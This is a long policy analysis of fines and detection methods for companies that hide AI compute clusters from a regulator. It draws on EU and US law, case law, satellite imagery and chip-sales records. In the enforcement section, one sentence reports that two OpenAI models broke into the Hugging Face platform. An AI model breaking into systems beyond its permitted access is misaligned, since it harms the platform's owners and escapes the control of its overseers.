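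A penalty based on rental value covers leased chips and grows with every day of concealment, by $5.76 million a day in the running example. However, it greatly understates the seriousness of a short violation. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can finish a training run at the MIRI draft's upper limit in under three hours, and three hours' rent would be about $600,000. The company would also argue that its chips were idle much of the time, so the act should charge rent for every hour the chips were undeclared, whether or not anyone used them.

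All three definitions leave out the building, the power supply and the network, which can add a great deal to the cost of a cluster. They also leave out the company's gain from keeping inspectors away. If hiding the chips was worth $10 billion to the company, even a penalty of four times their purchase price would deter it only if the probability of detection was at least 67%. An act could base the penalty on the highest of the three values, or on the company's gain where the agency can prove it.

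A published price per H100-equivalent would avoid years of argument between valuation experts. Based on 2025 prices, it would be $31,250. An operator that declared 80,000 H100-equivalents and hid 40,000 would then have $1.25 billion of undeclared hardware, regardless of who made the chips or what the operator paid for them. The agency would need to review the price regularly, but shouldn't lower it for violations that have already begun.

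## Fines scaled to turnover

Lawmakers do not have to value undeclared chips if they tie the maximum fine to turnover, which a company's accountants already calculate every year. The EU does this in its main digital laws. In the standing example, each percentage point of turnover adds $4 billion to the maximum fine, however many chips the company hid and whatever it paid for them.

### Maximum fines in four EU laws

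The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms handle illegal content and advertising, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) restrains "gatekeepers", the dominant platforms that other businesses rely on to reach their customers. The AI Act covers AI systems and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

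The table applies the maximum fines in these laws to the running example. The last column gives the lowest detection probability at which the maximum fine would offset a $1 billion gain.

| Law and offence | Maximum share of turnover | Standing example | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: breach of basic principles, or refusing the regulator access | 4% | $16 billion | 6.3% |
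| GDPR: failure to keep records or report a data breach | 2% | $8 billion | 12.5% |
| DSA: substantive breach | 6% | $24 billion | 4.2% |
| DSA: false or missing information | 1% | $4 billion | 25% |
| DMA: breach of a gatekeeper's duties | 10% (20% if repeated) | $40 billion | 2.5% |
| DMA: failure to notify, or false information | 1% | $4 billion | 25% |
| AI Act: banned uses of AI | 7% | $28 billion | 3.6% |
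| AI Act: most other breaches | 3% | $12 billion | 8.3% |
| AI Act: false information about AI systems | 1% | $4 billion | 25% |

The GDPR percentages are in Article 83 and the DMA percentages are in Article 30. An online commentary, *Article 52*, explains the DSA tiers, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* charts the AI Act's. The GDPR and the AI Act also set fixed sums of between €7.5 million and €35 million, which normally apply instead of the percentage if they are higher.

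If the authorities catch one offender in ten, a 3% maximum allows a fine of $12 billion, which is more than the necessary $10 billion, but a 1% maximum is far too low. If they catch one in fifty, only the DMA's maximum for repeat offenders is high enough. A five-year delay can also make the 3% maximum too low, since at a 10% discount rate that fine would cost the company only about $7.5 billion in today's money.

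The low maximum fine for false or missing information is a problem because hiding a cluster is that kind of offence. The clearest example is the DMA, which requires a company to notify the European Commission within two months of passing the gatekeeper thresholds. A company that fails to notify risks a fine of up to 1% of turnover, while one that accepts gatekeeper status and then breaks the rules risks up to 10%. This gap does little harm in practice, because the dominant platforms are well known and the Commission can designate them anyway. With compute clusters, the declaration may be the government's only way of learning that the site exists.

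EU merger law is better designed because it punishes failure to notify more heavily than misleading information. Companies risk fines of up to 10% of turnover for completing a large merger without notifying the Commission, and up to 1% for giving misleading information about one. An implementing act could likewise put deliberate failure to declare a cluster in the highest tier of fines.

EU law also uses periodic penalty payments. Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces the DSA provision that lets the Commission charge a large platform up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it withholds correct and complete information. At the maximum rate, the company in the standing example would pay about $55 million a day, nearly 40 times the $1.4 million a day it gains from its hidden cluster. After six months, the payments would total about $10 billion.

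But the payments begin only on a date the Commission sets in a decision, so they would cost the company nothing for the two years before anyone found the cluster. They are a good way to make a company answer questions once the agency knows what to ask. Drafters should also avoid copying the DSA's wording, because 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day could, read literally, mean $20 billion a day.

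### Counting the whole corporate group

A fine set as a percentage of turnover is useful only if the law specifies whose turnover counts. Suppose the company in the standing example puts its cluster in a subsidiary with a turnover of $50 million. A 3% fine would be $1.5 million if based on the subsidiary's turnover and $12 billion if based on the group's.

EU competition law uses the concept of an undertaking, an economic unit that can consist of several legally separate companies. A parent and a subsidiary belong to the same undertaking if the parent has decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that it presumes such influence when a parent owns all of a subsidiary's shares, unless the parent proves that the subsidiary acted independently. The preamble to the GDPR adopts the same concept for its fines.

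In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court explained what this means for data protection. Berlin's data protection authority had fined a German property company about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' personal data longer than necessary. A Berlin court stopped the case because German law required the authority to attribute the offence to an identified manager. The Court of Justice rejected that requirement and held that a company is liable for what anyone does in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if management knew nothing about it. The authority must still show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, which rules out strict liability.

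This would help an agency that found 120,000 undeclared chips but couldn't establish which executive had decided to hide them. *Deutsche Wohnen* is less helpful for collecting the fine, because the Court said that the concept of an undertaking matters for calculating the maximum fine but does not determine who is liable under the GDPR. A subsidiary could therefore face a fine based on its parent's turnover but have only its own assets to pay it, unless the law also made the parent liable.

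*ILVA* (2025) concerned a Danish furniture chain that kept the data of at least 350,000 former customers too long. Prosecutors asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner (about €200,000), based on the turnover of the group that owned the chain. The first court considered only the chain's turnover and imposed 100,000 kroner. The Court of Justice held that the group's turnover determines the maximum fine, and that a court must also consider the group's economic capacity when it sets the actual fine. Otherwise, a rich group could face a high maximum but pay a fine suited to a small subsidiary.

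The AI Act is less clear than the GDPR on whose turnover counts. Its clause on general-purpose models refers to the provider's turnover and doesn't mention an undertaking. In *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, the law firm Freshfields reads this as the turnover of the whole group, which fits the rest of EU law. But a company with billions at stake will argue otherwise, and adding one sentence to the act would prevent the dispute.

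### The AI Act's duty to notify

Among rules in force, the AI Act's notification duty is probably the closest to a duty to declare a compute cluster. A company that develops a general-purpose model and offers it in the EU must notify the Commission when the model's training exceeds 10^25 operations, the threshold in *Art 51*. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires notice within two weeks of the day the model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will. Developers can know this early because they plan training and allocate computing power in advance, according to the act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

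Few other countries have anything similar. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer. Only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models, and only 22% of all the provisions found were in binding law.

The duty applies to models, not to the chips that train them. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, the cluster in the running example would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 hours. But the company would probably have nothing to notify if it used the cluster only to answer customers' questions, or trained a model that it never offered in Europe. The Commission can designate a model that it learns about by other means, but only if somebody tells it about the model or the model is on sale.

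The penalty clause in the European Commission's *Article 101* is better suited to a register of clusters. The Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. The same maximum applies to giving false, incomplete or no answers to an information request and to refusing to let the Commission examine a model. This avoids the weakness of the American chemical weapons act, under which a company can lower its maximum fine by lying instead of refusing access.

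Article 101 lists what the Commission must consider when it sets a "periodic penalty payment" but doesn't specify when it may impose one or how large it can be. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, partly fills this gap. The text published by EUR-Lex allows payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover, but only for AI systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly. If a company that develops a model keeps ignoring questions about it, the Commission appears able only to impose further fines.

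*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets a five-year time limit for fines. If the conduct was continuing, the five years run from the day it ended. Each information request restarts the five years, up to a total of ten.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives a later enforcement date, August 2027, for models that were on the market before August 2025.

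The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* or 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he may have seen the letters. One set of requests covered safety, security and outside testing. According to Mondaq, another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

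Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies by October, and that a request doesn't mean the Commission has found a violation. No fine under Article 101 was publicly known by early December. The act's ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7% of turnover. The Commission sent more questions to Apple, Google and Meta that day, but under the DSA, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

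Four months is too short to judge the fines. The requests show that the Commission will question companies that haven't come forward, but these companies sell models under their own names, so the Commission knew whom to ask. It doesn't always know what is happening inside the companies. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a complaint from Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. He said the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

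### What companies have actually paid

The maximum fine is a poor guide to what a very rich company will pay. The table compares six EU fines, including some of the largest, with each company's turnover in the year before the decision. The shares of turnover are approximate, and the last column applies them to the standing example.

| Company and year | Fine | Legal maximum | Share of turnover | Same share in the standing example |
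|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2017 | €110 million | 1% for each of two offences | 0.44% | $1.8 billion |
| General Electric, 2019 | €52 million | 1% | 0.05% | $0.2 billion |
| Meta, 2023 | €1.2 billion | 4% | 1.1% | $4.3 billion |
| Illumina, 2023 (later withdrawn) | €432 million | 10% | 10% | $40 billion |
| Apple, 2025 | €500 million | 10% | 0.14% | $0.6 billion |
| X, 2025 | €120 million | 6% | about 5% | about $19 billion |

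Facebook's case is the closest to a false declaration. When it bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it couldn't reliably match the accounts of people who used both services. In 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission found that this had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff had known it. Facebook said the errors were unintentional. The Commission fined it less than 1% of the roughly $19 billion it had paid for WhatsApp.

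Facebook had given the false information twice, first in the merger notification and then in reply to a question, and the Commission fined it €55 million for each. If an implementing act also treated each false or missing declaration as a separate offence with its own 1% maximum, eight missed declarations could cost up to 8% of turnover, or $32 billion.

General Electric told the Commission that it wasn't developing an offshore wind turbine more powerful than its existing one. The Commission learned from another company that General Electric was already offering customers a turbine with twice the output. Hiding a product from a regulator resembles hiding a compute cluster, but the Commission fined General Electric only one-twentieth of the maximum.

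The European Commission fined Apple for preventing app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its store. Apple's turnover of $391 billion was almost the same as that of the company in the running example, which would pay less than $600 million if fined at the same rate. Because that company gained $1 billion from its hidden cluster, it would profit even if it were certain to be caught.

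The Commission imposed the maximum fine on Illumina, an American gene-sequencing company. Illumina had completed its purchase of Grail, which makes cancer tests, while the Commission was still reviewing the merger. The Commission said that Illumina had weighed the risk of a fine against the fee it would owe if the deal collapsed. Becker's theory predicts this calculation, and Illumina seems to have decided that the fine was worth risking. In 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no power to review the merger, and the Commission withdrew the fine.

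The Commission fined X in December 2025 for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, running an inadequate public register of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. X is privately owned, and the percentage in the table relies on press reports that put its 2024 revenue at $2.7 billion. How harsh a fine looks can depend on which companies are counted as part of the undertaking. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Commission was considering including the revenue of Elon Musk's other companies. If it had included SpaceX, with estimated revenue of around $13 billion, the fine would have been below 1% of the combined revenue.

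The smallest companies in the table paid the largest shares of turnover. Six cases under different laws can't prove a pattern, and Google is an exception, since its 2018 fine over Android was about 4.4% of turnover. Still, officials may find it hard to impose a sum that sounds enormous, even on a company that could easily pay it. An implementing act could help them by setting a starting point, such as 3% of turnover for deliberate concealment, and requiring the agency to give written reasons for any lower fine, including one at Apple's rate.

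### Where turnover is the wrong measure

Turnover measures sales, and some owners of large clusters sell very little. Safe Superintelligence, an AI laboratory founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. That sum would buy 96,000 H100s at the 2025 price. Because 3% of such a laboratory's turnover would be zero, its maximum fine under Article 101 would be the fixed €15 million, less than 1% of the price of the chips.

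The AI Act's protection for small companies would make this worse if an implementing act copied it. For most breaches involving AI systems, the Digital Omnibus limits fines on "small mid-caps" to the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum. WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda* says the original proposal described these companies as having up to 750 staff and €150 million in turnover. A laboratory with 300 staff and €10 million in turnover would face a fine of at most €300,000. Staff numbers and revenue can understate the size of an AI laboratory, which may have only 300 employees but chips worth billions.

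EU fines normally depend on turnover in the year before the decision, which can be far below a fast-growing company's current turnover. A company that has just sold a large division can also have a lower turnover than when it hid the cluster. The act could instead base fines on the highest annual turnover between the start of the violation and the decision.

The chips may also belong to an outside company. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that xAI planned to have a separate investment vehicle buy Nvidia chips and rent them to it for five years. If a similar vehicle owned the chips in the standing example and charged $2 an hour per chip, its turnover would be about $2.1 billion a year, and a 3% fine would be $63 million. The company using the chips might own no shares in the vehicle, so the two might not form one undertaking. An implementing act could avoid a dispute over this by requiring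 both the owner and any customer that uses most of a cluster to declare it, and by basing each customer's fine on its own group's turnover.

State bodies have no turnover in the usual sense. The GDPR lets each EU country decide whether its public authorities can be fined at all, and a fine on a ministry mostly moves money from one government account to another. If a defence ministry failed to declare a cluster, the state itself would be in breach, and the treaty would have to deal with that. State-owned companies do have turnover, but officials must decide how many of them form one undertaking. In a 2016 merger case involving the French energy company EDF, the Commission combined the turnover of China's state-owned energy companies because it doubted that they acted independently of the Chinese government. A rival state is unlikely to be strict enough with its own companies to combine their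 turnover in this way.

Basing the maximum fine on turnover can also make it absurdly high for a very rich company. The company in the standing example would face up to $12 billion for hiding 17 H100s, one more than the MIRI threshold. Those chips cost $531,250, so the maximum would be about 22,600 times their price. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of a breach, and the Commission would surely impose far less. But companies could easily use such a high maximum to argue against the whole law.

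In *Chmielewski* (2015), the Court of Justice rejected a large penalty for a missing declaration. A traveller had entered Hungary from Serbia with about €147,000 in cash without making the declaration EU law required, and Hungary fined him 60% of the amount. The Court found this disproportionate because the fine was meant to punish only the failure to declare, and the authorities could hold the cash while they checked where it came from.

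In the standing example, sixty per cent of the chips' price would be $2.25 billion, well below what deterrence requires. A company would certainly cite the case. The agency could answer that a traveller's undeclared cash is usually harmless, while a hidden cluster could allow forbidden training and make a rival state doubt the whole agreement. That answer would be stronger if the legislature had written it into the act. Politics may limit fines before the courts do. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht, who considers EU enforcement against the leading developers politically fragile.

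### Fixed caps and the cost of computing power

American states have preferred fixed maximum fines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

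If each of the eight missed declarations in the standing example counted as a separate violation, the company would owe at most $8 million under California's law and $22 million under New York's. The larger amount is what it takes in every half hour. Fines of this size could still matter to a developer that cares about its reputation, and both laws deal mainly with companies whose existence and products are public. Neither law is a model for penalizing a company that has decided to hide something valuable.

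California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have based penalties on the cost of computing power instead of turnover. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. If a developer's violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation. The bill valued computing power at average cloud prices, so a developer couldn't have reduced the penalty by owning its chips or buying them cheaply.

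This base works for a laboratory with no revenue, but the percentages were too low for a hidden cluster. A 90-day training run on all 120,000 chips in the standing example would cost about $518 million at $2 per chip per hour. The first penalty could be at most $52 million, and a later one at most $156 million. To reach $10 billion, the penalty would have to be about 19 times the cost of the run. There would also be no penalty if the cluster had trained no covered model.

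Under a separate rule in SB 1047, companies that operated large compute clusters had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The maximum penalty was $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations. The bill scaled developers' penalties to computing power but set fixed caps for cluster operators.

### Combining the measures

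Since no single measure works for every operator, an implementing act could set the maximum fine at the highest amount given by two or more measures. The table compares 3% of group turnover with four times the chips' purchase price. The pending American export-control bill would apply the same multiple to the value of transactions.

| Operator | 3% of turnover | Four times the chips' price | Greater of the two |
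|---|---|---|---|
| Standing example | $12 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Laboratory with no revenue and 96,000 chips | $0 | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Cloud provider with $50 million in turnover and 1,000 chips | $1.5 million | $125 million | $125 million |
| Company with $400 billion in turnover and 17 chips | $12 billion | $2.1 million | $12 billion |

The combination gives the laboratory and the cloud provider a reason to declare their chips, which turnover alone would not do, although neither could pay the full amount. It still leaves an excessive maximum fine for hiding 17 chips. To fix that, the act could apply the turnover percentage only to hidden holdings above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 H100-equivalents, and base the fine on hardware value below it. The act would have to count everything the group had hidden together, or a company would split its chips into batches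 small enough to stay under the threshold.

Since 2022, Australian competition law has set the maximum fine for a company at the greater of A$50 million and three times the benefit it obtained. If the court can't determine the benefit, it uses 30% of the company's Australian turnover during the breach instead. Under an implementing act that used worldwide turnover in the same way, the company in the standing example could face a fine of up to $240 billion for its two years of concealment. It would then have a strong reason to open its accounts and prove that it had gained only $1 billion, evidence the agency would struggle to find by itself.

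A fine of three times the company's gain from the offence deters only if the authorities catch at least one offender in three. Hidden clusters are hard to detect, so a law against them would probably need fines of at least ten times the gain.

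## Whether an undeclared cluster can be found

How large a fine must be depends on how likely the agency is to detect a violation. Before it can punish anyone, the agency must either find an undeclared site or discover that a declared site holds more chips than the operator reported, and then prove the violation to the standard a court requires. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats hidden data centres and unexplained computing at known ones as separate problems.

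Detection deters companies less when the agency can't prove its cases. An agency that finds half of all hidden clusters but can prove only 40% of those cases can penalize only 20% of violations, so the minimum fine needed to deter companies is two and a half times what it would be if the agency could prove every case.

### What satellite images show

Large data centres have several features that are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists a large, flat-roofed hall, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling equipment. Analysts can identify these in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres. A building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

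Cooling equipment is the most useful clue, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which has to leave the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this clue weakens as a site gets smaller, assuming that each H100-equivalent needs about one kilowatt.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
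|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Found on 43% of US commercial buildings |

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

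Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They can't rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Dispersed holdings are harder to find than a single large site.

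The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis with a small sample. Joshua Clymer wrote a program to classify satellite images, and it recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 MW but missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. The four misses are also weak evidence that the program can't detect such small sites, since a program that recognised half of them would still miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

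Finding an unknown data centre in a country is harder than recognising one in a satellite image. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch. If a country had five million commercial buildings and a program wrongly flagged one in 1,000, analysts would have 5,000 false leads to check. The images also cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering an area the size of Germany every quarter would cost at least $21 million a year.

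The amount of computing power that fits into 10 MW is also growing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates the chips in known data centres from satellite images, cooling equipment and official filings. Its *Google Omaha* (updated in September 2026) puts one site in Nebraska at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of IT power (the power for the computing equipment alone), or about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI expects newer chips to raise the ratio to about 2,290 by the third quarter of 2028. A 10 MW site would then hold nearly 23,000 H100-equivalents, so a limit fixed in megawatts would more than double in computing power.

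### What power records add

A data centre uses a lot of electricity at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An agency could therefore search electricity companies' records for large, steady loads. The cluster in the running example would draw about 120 MW if it used H100s, or about 52 MW if it used the newer chips that Epoch AI expects in Omaha.

The search would shortlist many innocent electricity customers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals can use similar amounts of power, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. With a threshold of 0.1 MW, the shortlist would be useless, because millions of ordinary American businesses use about that much.

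Power records and images work better together than either does alone. A paper mill and a data centre may have similar electricity bills, but they look different from above. Thermal images might also help show whether a suspected site is running. According to DataCentreNews UK, the satellite company SatVu says its images can capture activity day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, though SatVu has an interest in selling them.

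Koopmanschap and Barten say one weakness of power monitoring is that it needs electricity companies to cooperate. Getting that cooperation is a serious obstacle for a foreign government but much less of one for a national agency, because an implementing act can require the companies to hand over their records.

### How the detection limit compares with proposed thresholds

Most proposed thresholds are far below the size at which physical detection works well. The table compares four of them with that limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Two come from the MIRI draft and the 2024 American proposal. The other two come from 2025 plans that Koopmanschap and Barten list, *A Narrow Path* (by Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (by Aguirre). Both plans would require licences above a certain computing speed, which the table converts to H100-equivalents using the H100's 16-bit speed.

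| Proposal | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s | Compared with the detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 625 times lower |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 operations a second | 100 | 100 times lower |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 operations a second | 1,000 | 10 times lower |
| American proposal of 2024 | 10^20 operations a second | 101,000 | 10 times higher |

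Physical detection could help enforce the American threshold fairly well, at least against operators that don't hide their sites. It can do little to help enforce the MIRI threshold. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach the draft's upper limit for training in about 28 hours. An agency enforcing that draft would have to find most small clusters through records.

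Raising the declaration threshold to the detection limit would make the law easier to enforce, but would also let companies legally run undeclared clusters that could be used to break the training limits. It seems better to keep the threshold low and accept weaker detection of small clusters. Companies also usually gain less from hiding a small cluster, so a lower probability of detection may still be enough to deter them.

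### Extra chips at a declared site

Satellite images are less useful when an operator has declared a site but understated its contents. The images don't show the chips inside a building, and estimates based on cooling equipment are rough. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that the true cooling capacity can be up to twice or as little as half its estimate, depending on fan speed. For a site with 120,000 chips, the estimate could therefore fall between 60,000 and 240,000, so a false declaration of 80,000 could look plausible.

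Images are better at revealing new equipment. The AI company xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation and reports that xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. An image from October 2025 showed 12. Turbines stand outdoors, but a company can install more chips without changing anything outside if the building has spare power and cooling.

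Old images can also help to date a violation. The Federation compared images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. On 21 April 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. An agency could use the same method to check an operator's claim that its hidden hall had opened only last month. Images taken during construction may also show the hall's layout before the roof covers it.

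### Matching declarations to other records

Records can reveal clusters that look ordinary from outside. An agency could begin with chip sales, since few companies make advanced AI chips and they know their direct customers. For each operator, it would take the number of chips in the previous declaration, add those bought or transferred in, and subtract those transferred out or certified as destroyed. The result is the number the operator should declare next.

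For example, if a company declares 500,000 chips in January, then buys 150,000, sells 20,000 and destroys 10,000 during the next quarter, it should declare 620,000 in April. If it declares only 500,000, the agency can ask it to account for the other 120,000.

This method finds large gaps more reliably than small ones. If 1% of the entries are wrong, a company with 620,000 chips could have an innocent discrepancy of 6,200, or 388 times the MIRI threshold. Serial numbers would reduce this problem by letting the agency match individual chips instead of totals.

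The agency could also search customs data for importers that bought AI chips but appear in no declaration, and for declared operators that imported more than they reported. An import entry normally names the importer and gives the date, the value and a description of the goods. At the 2025 price, 40,000 H100s would have a customs value of about $1.25 billion, which should be noticeable even if the goods were described only as "computer parts". Customs data won't show what happened to chips after a domestic resale, so resellers need to report their sales as well.

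Sales and customs records identify a cluster's owner but often not its location. Power contracts can supply the address, because a large data centre normally needs a grid connection that its owner must request well in advance. The agency would compare every large connection with the register and ask customers with no matching entry what they use the electricity for. This works only for sites much larger than a cluster of 16 H100s, which needs about 16 kilowatts.

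Finally, the agency can check building permits and environmental permits for generators or water use. Similarly, Massachusetts environmental authorities manually compared satellite images with permit records and identified 3,000 places where somebody had filled in wetland without a permit (Handan-Nader, Ho and Liu, 2020). Those violations were visible outdoors, and a data hall with no permit problems could still contain undeclared chips. But the example shows that a government can find many violations by comparing two sets of information it could already obtain.

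### How much researchers have traced

Without legal powers, Epoch AI has used this kind of matching to trace 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, or about 78%, to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, about eight times the number in the standing example. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

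These figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and outside analysts, and it tracks who owns chips, not who uses them. At its launch in April 2026, the database covered the largest American cloud companies, xAI and Chinese customers (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Epoch AI says it has no definitive breakdown of the other owners. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added estimates of the computing capacity that five leading AI developers use. Usage estimates matter for a register because companies often rent the clusters they use.

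Researchers know much less about where the chips are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data to list over 500 systems, which made up an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch AI's later map of large data centres covered about 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered by November 2025. A year later, the map included 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. The largest by computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, nine times as many as the hidden cluster in the running example.

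The 15% figure is not the chance of finding a hidden cluster, because Epoch AI was looking for the biggest sites and had no power to demand documents. A government with that power should do much better against ordinary data centres. But most of the sites on the map belong to companies that talk about them openly, so the map is little evidence of what anyone could find if the owner wanted secrecy. 404 Media also quotes Epoch AI's warning that many smaller sites, below 100 MW, could add up to significant computing power. With the newest chips, the cluster in the standing example would be one of these smaller sites.

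### What reports from third parties change

Requiring chip sellers to report their sales could help an agency catch offenders. It could also make operators declare truthfully from the start, because they would know the agency already had the sales figures.

Evidence for this comes from a Danish tax experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both groups. Some letters said that an audit was certain, and others gave a 50% chance.

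The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had already reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported most income in Denmark, so the overall rate of evasion was modest. Both the earlier audits and the letters made people report more of the income that no third party had reported. They had no effect on income that third parties reported, because there was hardly any evasion there to deter.

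The experiment suggests that the same person may be honest about one kind of income and dishonest about another, depending on what the authority can check. As its title suggests, people who don't cheat may simply be unable to. For clusters, sellers could report how many chips a company bought, much as employers report salaries. The location of the chips, the links between them and transfers within a corporate group would still be known only to the company, like income that only the taxpayer knows about. An agency should therefore get purchase figures from sellers and save most of its inspections for what sellers can't report.

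The comparison has limits. A Danish employee can't easily persuade a large employer to file a false report, but a chip reseller with one very rich customer might be easier to persuade. Some operators also design their own chips, so no outside seller can report a sale, but the factory that makes the chips could report how many it delivered. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so the agency would deal with few manufacturers. Auditors may miss some income that nobody else reports, which would make the true difference in Denmark even larger.

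### Companies that simply don't file

An agency looking for hidden clusters has to distinguish them from sites whose owners are merely late to declare. The EU's experience with energy reporting suggests there could be many late owners. Data centres whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts, enough for roughly 500 H100s, must report their energy and water use to a European database. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* gives the first deadline as 15 September 2024 and later ones as 15 May each year.

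By June 2025, 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres (35%) had filed for the first period. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by consultants, gives figures for each country.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reports included | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
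| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The 35% is not a true compliance rate, because both the 770 reports and the estimate of 2,199 data centres include sites too small to have a duty to report. Only 608 of the reporting data centres were known to exceed the 500-kilowatt threshold. If a third of the 2,199 were below it, for example, the rate would be about 41%. The rate would be lower if the estimate left out many large sites, which it could have done because it comes largely from a website where operators list their sites voluntarily.

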